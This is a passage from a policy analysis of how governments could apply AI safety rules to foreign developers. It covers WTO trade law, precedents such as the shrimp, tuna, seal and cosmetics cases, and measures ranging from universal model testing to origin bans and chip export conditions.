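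Computing power limits how much of the most advanced training could move abroad. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite images, estimated the site's power from them, and worked out which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity as the central estimate for Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

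The difference extends to chip production and computing capacity. Huawei is set to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* In 2025 the United States had roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China had 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). An American developer would not find enough capacity in China for its largest training runs.

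The foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies use does not fill this gap. It totals 1 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as Colossus 2, but it is spread over many sites and customers, and a single training run needs closely connected chips. A smaller run needs fewer chips and can still produce a dangerous model, especially one built for a narrow purpose.

Chinese models are only four to seven months behind, a shorter lag than China's much smaller computing power would suggest. One explanation is that catching up takes less computing than leading, partly because followers can read published research and train on the answers of stronger models. In that case, a rule that slowed American developers would also slow their followers somewhat, and Sacks's handicap would be smaller than it looks. Whether this is so remains open, and Stein-Perlman listed it among the questions that decide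 whether American rules would narrow America's lead. Chinese developers have also become very efficient with their chips. To the extent that this explains the short lag, they would keep advancing while American developers waited.

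## What does trade law let a government demand of foreign providers?

World Trade Organization (WTO) law generally lets a government hold foreign and domestic developers to the same safety rule, which can stop foreign developers from undercutting domestic ones. WTO rules forbid a government to treat imports worse than domestic products, but let it treat its own producers worse. The hard cases concern what a developer did in its laboratory abroad, before there was anything to import. Even in those cases, WTO judges have allowed more than governments often assume.

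### Why the rules run one way

The basic duty is national treatment. Article III:4 of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, requires a government to give imports treatment "no less favourable" than it gives like domestic products in any law that affects their sale. The article does not stop a government from treating domestic products less favourably than imports.

If Canada required an outside audit of Canadian AI laboratories but let Californian ones sell without it, the United States would have no complaint. The Canadian laboratories would have one, but only governments can bring WTO cases, and Canada would not bring one against itself. For the same reason, WTO law offered no remedy to Australian makers of hearing aids or to British pig farmers.

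If Canada audited only foreign laboratories, it would normally break the rule. If it audited every laboratory, it would be much less likely to, but equal wording isn't always enough, because WTO judges also look at a law's effect on competition. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, gives the example of a law that applies only to companies above a certain size. If every local company is likely to stay below the threshold, a government could use the law to burden only foreign companies.

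Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a government must also treat foreign countries alike. Canada could not audit Chinese laboratories and exempt similar Korean ones unless an exception applied, such as the one for national security.

### What the TBT Agreement adds

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers compulsory product rules and the procedures for checking that products meet them. Four of its provisions matter most here:

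| Provision | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.1 | Product rules must treat imports no less favourably than like products from home or from other countries | Hiring software from Seoul and Munich must meet the same accuracy standard |
| Article 2.2 | Product rules must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security | A ban is hard to defend if a warning would protect people equally well |
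| Article 5.1 | Conformity assessment must be open to foreign suppliers on equal terms, and no stricter than adequate confidence requires | A government cannot send only foreign providers to a notified body |
| Article 6 | Governments must accept foreign assessments whenever possible, if satisfied that these give equivalent assurance | A Korean certificate can replace a European one if the EU trusts the Korean assessor |

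Article 5.1 applies most directly to how providers show that they comply. Under it, a government may not make this harder for foreign providers than for domestic ones, but it may make it easier. Australia could therefore lawfully accept European certificates from German manufacturers while refusing them from Australian ones.

Article 6 limits governments less than it appears to, because the importing government decides whether a foreign assessment is good enough. A regulator with good reason to doubt foreign assessors can refuse their certificates. Two governments can sign a mutual recognition agreement, under which each accepts the other's assessments. The WTO's 2024 report *Trading with Intelligence* cites a study that found such agreements tend to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 percent. That increase is a good reason to sign one, but if one country's assessors are careless, the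 agreement gives the firms they certify easier access to both markets.

Under Article 2.5, a product rule is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily if it pursues one of the aims listed in the agreement and accords with a relevant international standard. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, thinks the EU's AI Act could benefit from this presumption, depending on how the EU uses such standards. But Azevedo adds that the AI standards so far are mostly guidelines. They leave governments so much discretion that it would be hard to show that a particular law follows them.

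### Is a model a good or a service?

The GATT and the TBT Agreement cover only goods, while services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A surgical robot that contains AI is clearly a good, and a chatbot that people use through a website looks like a service. Model weights that a company downloads and runs on its own computers are harder to classify.

A government's right to discriminate against foreign chatbots could depend on whether they are goods or services. Article III:4 of the GATT bars governments from treating any imported good worse than a like domestic one. Article XVII of the GATS requires the equivalent for services, called national treatment, only in the sectors that a government has listed, and subject to any limits it has listed with them. Of the 141 such lists the WTO counted, 84 include computer services, but only 53 cover the whole sector. A country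 that had listed no computer services could lawfully require safety tests of foreign chatbots and exempt its own, but the same rule would break the GATT if chatbots were goods.

A government must then decide how to classify the service. Chander imagines a phone app that judges whether a mark on someone's skin is cancerous. The app both processes data and gives a medical diagnosis, and Chander concludes that the more specific description, medical diagnosis, would probably apply. A country that had opened its market for data processing but not for health care could therefore keep the app out. WTO members have on average made commitments in only about a third of service subsectors, so classification could matter for many uses of AI.

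The WTO report calls the development and use of AI "at its core, a computer service". *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, also argues that generative AI should not in general be treated as goods. Yet in 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, which deals with goods. Azevedo estimates that governments had notified about 500 measures on digital products to that committee by July 2024. This suggests that few governments want to fight over the classification, but a country that was losing a case could still raise it.

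A government that breaks one of these rules can still rely on the exceptions in Article XX of the GATT or Article XIV of the GATS. Both cover measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health, among other aims. Governments have often lost disputes because of the articles' opening paragraphs, which forbid them to apply a measure as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as disguised protectionism.

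### Three cases about how a product was made

Process rules are controversial in trade law because a finished product may look the same whether or not its maker followed them. Three disputes over animals are the best guide to how WTO judges would treat a process rule.

The first concerned shrimp. The United States required its own trawlers to use nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape, and it banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles in a similar way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, accepted that the ban served a permitted aim, conserving an exhaustible natural resource. It found enough of a connection with the United States because the turtles migrated through American waters, among others. It did not decide whether a government may protect something with no connection to its territory.

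The United States still lost because of how it applied the ban. It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme it used at home, whatever their conditions. It turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the boat came from an uncertified country. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but gave the four complainants about four months. It had also negotiated a treaty with some countries but not with others.

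The United States kept the ban but changed how it applied it. It began to accept foreign programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and tried to negotiate an agreement in Asia to protect turtles. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, holding that it had to make a serious effort to negotiate but did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing the ban.

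In the second dispute, Tuna II, Mexico objected to the American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". Mexican boats often found tuna by chasing and encircling dolphins, which ruled out the label. In 2012 the Appellate Body applied Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement in two steps. It first found that the label rules harmed the competitive position of Mexican tuna. It then found that this harm did not come only from a legitimate distinction, because the United States was strict about the method the Mexicans used and lax about other methods, in other oceans, that also killed dolphins.

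The United States then tightened its requirements for other fisheries in line with the risk to dolphins, and finally won the case in December 2018. By then, WTO arbitrators had allowed Mexico to retaliate with trade measures worth $163 million a year. A government can therefore treat production methods differently, but it has to be as strict about similar dangers caused by its own producers or by producers in friendly countries.

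The third dispute was about seal products, which the EU had banned because many Europeans thought seal hunting cruel. The ban had an exception for traditional Inuit hunts, among others. Canada and Norway complained, and the Appellate Body ruled in 2014. It rejected the first judges' reason for applying the TBT Agreement, because the ban depended on who had hunted the seal and why, and did not set characteristics for the product. It declined to decide whether the ban was instead a rule on production methods related to the product.

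Under the GATT, the Appellate Body found that the EU's ban on seal products disadvantaged Canadian and Norwegian products, since nearly all of Greenland's qualified for the Inuit exception and most of theirs did not. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, even though most of the hunting took place outside the EU. It left open whether the GATT's public morals exception stops at a government's own borders, because neither side had argued that it did. The EU lost because it had not justified letting Inuit hunts cause the same suffering as commercial hunts, and had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use the Inuit exception. The EU amended the ban's exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

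### A ban on models trained without outside tests

Suppose a country banned every general-purpose model whose developer had not let outside experts test it for dangerous abilities during training. The ban would cover domestic and foreign developers alike, and another government would challenge it.

The judges would first have to decide which treaty applies. According to Azevedo's account of the seal case, a production method must have a "sufficient nexus" to a product's characteristics to count as related to it. A test that leads a developer to remove a dangerous ability might qualify because it changes the model, while a duty to protect the weights from theft during training probably would not. A more recent panel, which ruled on the EU's treatment of palm-oil fuels, took a fairly broad view of product characteristics, so a future panel might bring more process rules under the TBT Agreement.

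If the model counted as a service, a process rule would be less unusual. Chander points out that governments routinely regulate how people provide services, because customers can't easily inspect the result. Governments license accountants and engineers based on their education and methods, and a rule on how developers test their models is not very different.

The complaining government would next have to show discrimination. Customers could easily replace a tested model with an untested one, so judges would probably treat the two as competing products. If most untested models came from abroad, the ban would put foreign developers at a disadvantage. Under the TBT Agreement, the government that imposed the ban could argue that the disadvantage came only from a legitimate difference in risk, provided it was equally strict with its own developers. The seal ruling rejected that defense under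 the GATT, so there the government would have to rely on the treaty's exceptions.

The exception for human life seems the best fit. Stolen weights could be used to attack people anywhere, which gives the importing country a connection to a foreign laboratory similar to its connection to a migrating turtle. The connection would be much weaker for an accident that could harm only the laboratory's own computers. The public order exception in the GATS is narrower, because it requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

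The main issue in the dispute would probably be whether the ban was necessary. The complaining government would propose testing the finished model before sale, which restricts trade less. That objection is strong if the ban aims to keep dangerous products off the market, but weak if it aims to prevent thefts and accidents during training, because a test before sale comes too late to prevent them. The ban is therefore easiest to defend as necessary when its aim has least to do with the product, but that is also when it fits the TBT Agreement worst.

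The complaining government could also argue that the ban achieves little, because a developer that doesn't need the importing country's customers can skip the tests and train the model anyway. The importing government would then need evidence that its market was large enough to change how developers behave.

Even if the ban passed these legal tests, the government could lose on how it applied the ban, as the United States did over shrimp. The government should accept foreign tests of comparable quality, judge each developer separately whatever its home country's laws, give everyone the same time to adapt, explain its refusals, and avoid exempting a favoured domestic laboratory. Such a ban would have a fair chance, but this prediction is based on cases about animals because no panel has ruled on a government's AI rules.

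### The EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics

The EU has tried a process rule of this kind. In 1993 it decided that from 1998 it would ban the sale of cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals. It postponed the ban twice, officially because alternative tests weren't ready. In 2000 the European Commission proposed to replace the sales ban with a ban on testing inside the EU, partly because it feared that a sales ban would break WTO rules.

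That would have restricted European laboratories but not foreign ones. A French company could not have tested a face cream on rabbits in Lyon, but it could have had the test done abroad and sold the cream at home. The European Parliament insisted on a sales ban, and in 2003 the EU adopted both bans. The ban on testing finished cosmetics took effect in September 2004, and the ban on testing ingredients in March 2009. Selling newly tested products also became illegal in March 2009, except where companies had used animals to study the most complex effects, such as harm from repeated doses or harm to reproduction.

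For four years, a company that was barred from testing for those effects in the EU could still run the tests abroad and sell the product in Europe. The EU closed this gap on 11 March 2013 by completing the sales ban, even though some of the tests still had no alternatives.

Some members of a European trade association had tested ingredients on animals so they could sell cosmetics in Japan and China, and wanted to know whether they could sell the same products in Britain, then an EU member. A British court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in September 2016 that the place of the test did not matter. The EU could ban a product if the company relied on the animal test results to prove its safety to European authorities. A company that proved safety in some other way could sell the product in the EU as well as abroad.

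No government has brought a WTO case against the ban. This doesn't prove that the ban is lawful, since a government may not bring a case because it has too little at stake or sympathises with the aim. Still, the ban has been in full force for more than 13 years, though the Commission once thought it too risky.

The ruling also made the ban easier to enforce, because European officials can check the safety file instead of inspecting a laboratory in Shanghai. The drawback is that the ban doesn't stop all animal testing by companies that sell in Europe. An AI rule could also be enforced through the file, and in one respect it would be easier to police. An AI developer would have to include a required test, which the regulator could ask the outside tester to confirm, whereas a cosmetics company complies by leaving a forbidden test out.

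### Complaints about the AI Act

China has been the main critic of the EU's AI Act at the WTO, even though the Act's wording treats foreign and European providers mostly alike. In March 2022 China raised a "specific trade concern", a formal objection that governments discuss in committee. According to Azevedo, China thought the Act defined AI systems too broadly, and asked the EU to remove authorities' power to demand a system's source code. The EU replied that the definition built on one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that authorities could ask for source code only with a reasoned request. China later objected to the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that the fines followed the model of existing laws such as the GDPR.

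None of this seems to have changed the Act much. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, studied 47 concerns about digital products in the committee and found that all but one involved China, the EU or the United States. China had raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU measures. Lachmann found that the EU explained its position on the AI Act but hardly took up China's suggestions, since its final definition was still broad. The EU treats the Act as a flagship law, which leaves a technical committee little room to bargain over it.

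The Act's bans may be harder to defend under trade law than its conformity assessments. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that these bans, which cover uses such as social scoring, could conflict with both agreements. A ban restricts trade more than a testing requirement does, so the EU would have to show that no milder measure would work.

China has a stronger case against another EU proposal. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports that a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks. According to Third World Network, China objected in the WTO's services council that the draft relied on "non-technical risks" and targeted 18 sectors. Because the draft would openly discriminate between countries, the EU would probably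 have to rely on a security exception. A safety test that applies to every provider is much easier to defend.

### A court that cannot hear appeals

A government that brought a case over an AI rule might never get a final ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Panels still decide cases, but the losing government can stall a case indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

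The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so China could still get a final ruling against the AI Act. The United States has not joined. If it lost a case over an AI measure, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The EU could do the same if it lost to the United States.

Trade rules still have some influence. Lachmann notes that governments keep raising the same concerns partly to keep pressing others to justify themselves. Lawmakers also worry in advance about breaking the rules, as in the cases of the British pig farmers and the delayed cosmetics ban. A government may therefore hold back from a lawful measure for fear of a case that nobody would bring or could finish.

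### Do digital rules single out American companies?

American complaints about foreign digital rules matter more than China's because Washington has been willing to back them with tariffs. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out the American case. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to a year's work for 355 engineers. The law imposes special duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, and ITIF counts five American companies among them but only one Chinese service. According to ITIF, American companies have also paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines, although they supply only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

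ITIF argues that Europe's rules take money and engineers from the companies that compete with China, while Chinese developers face nothing comparable at home. It expects China to fill the resulting gap in the market.

European regulators reply that their laws apply to any company that meets the same conditions. The Digital Markets Act uses thresholds for size and number of users, and most of the platforms that pass them happen to be American. The GDPR figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Large American technology companies run much of their European business through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales within the EU don't count as imports, so the 10 percent understates their share of the market. Maximum fines also rise with turnover, so the largest companies can face the largest fines. Companies are still contesting some of the largest fines in court, so ITIF's 83 percent probably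 measures fines imposed, not fines paid.

ITIF's argument about enforcement is stronger. European regulators can collect a fine from Meta's Irish subsidiary, but they had no similar way to collect one from DeepSeek. American companies can face a heavier burden than Chinese ones because they have more assets in Europe to seize, even if nobody intended it. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) makes a related point, that domestic rules can favour local producers unintentionally. But fining American companies less would not make it easier to fine DeepSeek.

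### Tariffs and approvals

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. In a joint trade statement with the EU on 21 August, the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce charges for using telecoms networks. The statement did not mention the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation.

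Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, the French AI developer, as a possible target.

The EU has kept the AI Act, but in July 2026 it postponed the high-risk duties for all providers, saying that standards were late. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, though the official explanation is plausible by itself.

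The American threats lost some force in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. The government still has other powers, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices it judges unfair. Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at goods council meeting* lists Section 301 investigations and tariffs among WTO members' new concerns in 2026.

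Smaller partners have made more specific promises. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea committed not to discriminate against American companies in its laws on digital services. Mok expected South Korea's AI law, which took effect two months later, to be poorly received in Washington while the two countries were still negotiating tariffs.

Korea also agreed to lift its limit of 50,000 cars a year per manufacturer on American cars that meet American safety standards instead of Korean ones. Korean carmakers still have to meet the Korean standards at home. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to accept American standards for cars and FDA approvals for medicines and medical devices.

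These deals let companies from different countries show compliance in different ways. WTO law allows such differences between foreign and domestic companies, but not necessarily between companies from different foreign countries. A Japanese manufacturer whose home tests were just as thorough could argue that Indonesia should accept them too, and Japan's government could bring a case.

The Indonesian promise already affects AI, because the medical devices the FDA authorises include software that reads medical scans. An American company with that authorisation should be able to rely on it in Indonesia. An Indonesian start-up with similar software would need Indonesia's own approval or would have to seek approval in the United States first, and it could not use WTO law to demand the same treatment as the American company.

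## Which measures would close the gap?

Applying the same safety test to every capable model offered in a market, wherever its developer is based, is the measure most likely to close the gap. The government would also need to impose obligations on local firms that host foreign models or build on them, because those are the firms it can enforce rules against. Neither measure would cover a dangerous model that a foreign developer trains but never releases. Conditions on computer chips or an agreement between governments might cover such a model, but both are hard to achieve. Banning models by country of origin is easier to announce but improves safety less than it appears to.

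### One test for every capable model

In July 2026, while American officials were weighing bans on Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed judging models by what they can do instead of where they come from (Anthropic, 2026). He argued that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through compulsory safety testing before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what people intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) adds that a model that fails should stay off the American market, and that the government should be able to withdraw a model if later tests expose a flaw.

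Such a rule closes the gap in text, because a laboratory in Hangzhou would have to pass the same test as one in San Francisco. It also closes the gap in route if the same testers examine both. The gap in enforcement remains, since a developer with no American business could skip the test and post its weights online.

Testing a Chinese model is possible. A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the British and American testing institutes released a joint evaluation, which found the model's hacking ability significantly below that of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. If it had published them at launch, a bad result would have come too late to recall any copies. The rule would therefore have to make developers wait before releasing weights, and a foreign developer could ignore that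 too.

The EU and California identify advanced models mainly by the computation used to train them, and a distilled model can stay below their thresholds. A government could instead run a short screening test on every widely used model and fully examine the strongest ones.

Inspectors learn little about development-stage risk by testing the finished model, and they may also miss some dangers in the product. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to agree. Amodei thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because it has its own interest in preventing them.

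A test that applies equally to all developers has a good chance of complying with WTO rules. David Sacks objects that models would wait in long queues. The Kimi evaluation took a week at most, although it covered only hacking. China might also refuse to submit models to an American agency. Just Security replies that China itself screens every public AI service, including foreign ones.

Few governments have a testing requirement that they could extend to foreign developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators wanted to give the government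 power to stop unsafe releases.

### Duties on local firms that use foreign models

American food law makes importers check their foreign suppliers. Under the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, which grew out of a 2011 law, an importer must analyse the hazards in each food, review the supplier's safety record, and check that the supplier's methods protect consumers as well as American rules would. If a hazard could cause serious illness or death, the usual check is a yearly audit of the foreign plant. The FDA inspects the importer's records in the United States. If the food has no American owner or buyer when it arrives, the foreign owner must name an agent in the country to take on these duties. In July 2019 the FDA sent its first warning letter under the programme, to an importer of tahini linked to a salmonella outbreak.

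In an AI version, companies that host a foreign model for others or build products on it would take the importer's role. Before offering Kimi, for example, an American cloud company would have to obtain test results for that exact version and record its origin. It would then have to watch for incidents and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Companies offering the same unmodified model could rely on one good test. A modified copy would need a fresh check because, according to the House committee, anyone can strip out a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

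Regulating the firms that deploy AI addresses the gap in enforcement. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that even a small country can enforce rules against firms that deploy AI on its territory, because it needs no help from foreign governments. They add that firms that comply will want their competitors to comply too. They expect governments to find developers much harder to regulate.

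The food programme depends on a commercial relationship between importer and supplier, which is often missing in AI. A foreign plant lets the importer's auditor in because it wants the order, but a company that downloads free weights has nothing to withhold from the developer. This may be changing, as the House committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A large cloud company could ask for safety documents in those negotiations. Without such a contract, the duty can cover open weights but does little to reduce risks that arise during development.

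Companies also have to know which model they are using. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the committee warns that tracing the result is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, note that the US government and companies still struggle to establish where even ordinary software code comes from, although the government has required lists of software components since 2021.

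The Trump administration has considered a milder version, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Chinese embassy responded that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it.

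An earlier draft order went further and would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked it. Hosting duties that apply only to Chinese models would also be much harder to defend at the WTO than duties that apply to every untested model. A neutral version would let a developer's own test satisfy its customers' duty, and would hold American and foreign developers' tests to the same standard.

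### Representatives with money at stake

A government could make a foreign provider's authorised representative pay the provider's fines, or require the provider to deposit money before it sells. Customs authorities similarly make importers post a bond to guarantee duties. Either measure would make fines collectable and so narrow the enforcement gap.

In the earlier example of a firm weighing a move abroad, a fine had to reach about €117 million to keep the firm at home, because regulators collected so little of it. If a deposit guaranteed full collection, a fine of about €23 million would be enough.

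A firm that plans to ignore the law won't pay a deposit, so the government has to tie the deposit to something the firm needs, such as a place in an app store or access to payments. A representative with real liability is useful partly because it would refuse clients that looked dangerous. Before signing, it might ask how a developer tests its models and protects its weights, which would give the measure some effect on risk during development. A developer that gives its weights away and wants no local customers would have no reason to appoint a representative.

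A deposit that only foreign firms had to pay would be open to challenge under trade law. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States over unusually large customs bonds for some imported shrimp, because the United States had not shown that the extra security was reasonable. It would be safer to require a deposit from any provider, domestic or foreign, that lacks enough local assets to cover a fine. The most likely opponents are the representatives, whose business depends on low risk, and small foreign providers, which could least afford the deposit.

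### Removal through app stores and cloud hosts

When a foreign developer ignores a regulator, the regulator can turn to the companies that distribute the developer's product. South Korea and Italy had DeepSeek's app removed from their app stores this way, but its website stayed up. Cloud companies matter more than app stores for business customers. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, so an order to those providers would affect Airbnb's use of Qwen even though Alibaba has already published the weights.

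The largest open-weight models still depend on such hosts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few companies have that much spare hardware, so most will rent it. Smaller models, including those distilled from the large ones, can run on a company's own machines, where a host's controls don't apply.

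*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that 15 already have a commercial basis at a major provider. They work against ordinary users when the host cooperates. None was adequate against a capable state that hosts the model itself. Modifying a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although the host's own controls can survive.

Removal closes part of the gap in enforcement but does not affect development. It also requires a rule to enforce. A removal order would be fairly safe under trade law if the model had failed a test that applied to all models, but an order that singled out one country's models would need a security exception. Hosts may object to policing their customers. Developers may object if an app store or cloud company decides what is illegal instead of a public authority, as happened when Berlin reported DeepSeek's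 app to Apple and Google.

### Bans by country of origin

American officials have several ways to restrict Chinese models. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List. In June 2026 a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). Axios reports that Commerce circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its supply chain powers. Representative Bill Huizenga has proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models (Bloomberg, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026).

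The Entity List is a poor tool for keeping a model out, because it restricts exports and a downloaded model is an import. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its weights. The House committee reports that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. A listing can still cut a developer off from American chips and software, and it may scare customers away.

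The broadest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced that January, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Starting 180 days after becoming law, it would ban imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of AI technology to China. Wilful violations would carry the criminal penalties of U.S. export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison. Downloading DeepSeek's weights would presumably count as importing them. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, published by Hawley's office, gives the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The bill had no cosponsors when it was introduced, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025).

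Gupta and Reddie argue that the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers all software. They note that PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, contains code from Chinese contributors, as do many other tools that American laboratories use every day. An American company could therefore break the law without using a Chinese model. They also doubt that the government has enough staff to enforce the bill.

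Amodei argues that a narrower ban, on business use, would protect American AI companies from competition and leave the danger in place, because the people most likely to misuse a model for a cyberattack are not legitimate American businesses. The Chinese model that worries him most might be an unpublished one, trained in secret for the Chinese army. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, objects that a ban would also deprive American companies of the low prices and control over data that attract them to these models. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

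Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic did not sign it and supports action against large-scale distillation. Just Security considers such action an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open-source competitors. It proposes sending complaints about copying to the US International Trade Commission, which can already block imports that infringe intellectual property.

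The best argument for a ban is about dependence more than safety testing. The House committee recalls that the House's intelligence committee warned about Huawei's telecoms equipment in 2012, that small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. On this view, restricting Chinese models early would cost less than removing them once they were embedded in thousands of products. But software is easier to replace than radio towers, and a business worried about dependence can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which nobody else can switch off. Hidden flaws are a stronger reason for caution, especially in government systems.

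Congress is concentrating on Chinese systems. Zhou describes a House bill of October 2026 that would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and extend it to models derived from Chinese ones. WTO rules on national treatment exempt government purchases, and China has not joined the separate agreement that opens those purchases to foreign suppliers. A ban on private use would break the WTO's rules against discrimination between countries unless the United States could justify it on national security grounds.

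A ban on Chinese models would not cover untested models from other countries. Uren notes reports that Beijing is itself considering export controls on China's open-weight models, partly because powerful models with easily removed safeguards could cause chaos at home.

### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and co-authors (2023) proposed holding governments responsible for overseeing their AI developers. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for meeting international standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. The United States, for example, checks whether foreign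 governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government does not, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States.

This measure could close all three gaps, because each developer would face inspectors from its own government. It is also one of the few that address risks during development. A certified government could enter laboratories within its borders and check how staff guard the weights and use unreleased models, which a foreign regulator usually cannot do. It could also stop its developers from publishing untested weights. Weights from an uncertified country would still spread online, since a ban on goods doesn't stop downloads.

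The proposal is vulnerable under trade law because it judges whole countries. The United States initially lost the shrimp dispute partly because it judged countries instead of boats, so the certified countries should let a careful developer in an uncertified country qualify on its own, perhaps by admitting foreign inspectors. That would be fairer to the developer, but it would reduce the pressure on its government.

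The scheme would also need the United States or China, and preferably both. If Britain, Japan and Canada joined without either, they would have to refuse any goods made with the help of ChatGPT or Qwen, which would hurt them far more than it hurt OpenAI or Alibaba. Few countries would qualify today, as Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in their sample are in binding law. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity.

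### Conditions on chips and computing power

A country that makes advanced chips can attach conditions to their export. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would do this in an extreme form. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required the government to approve AI products before release. It would also immediately ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws.

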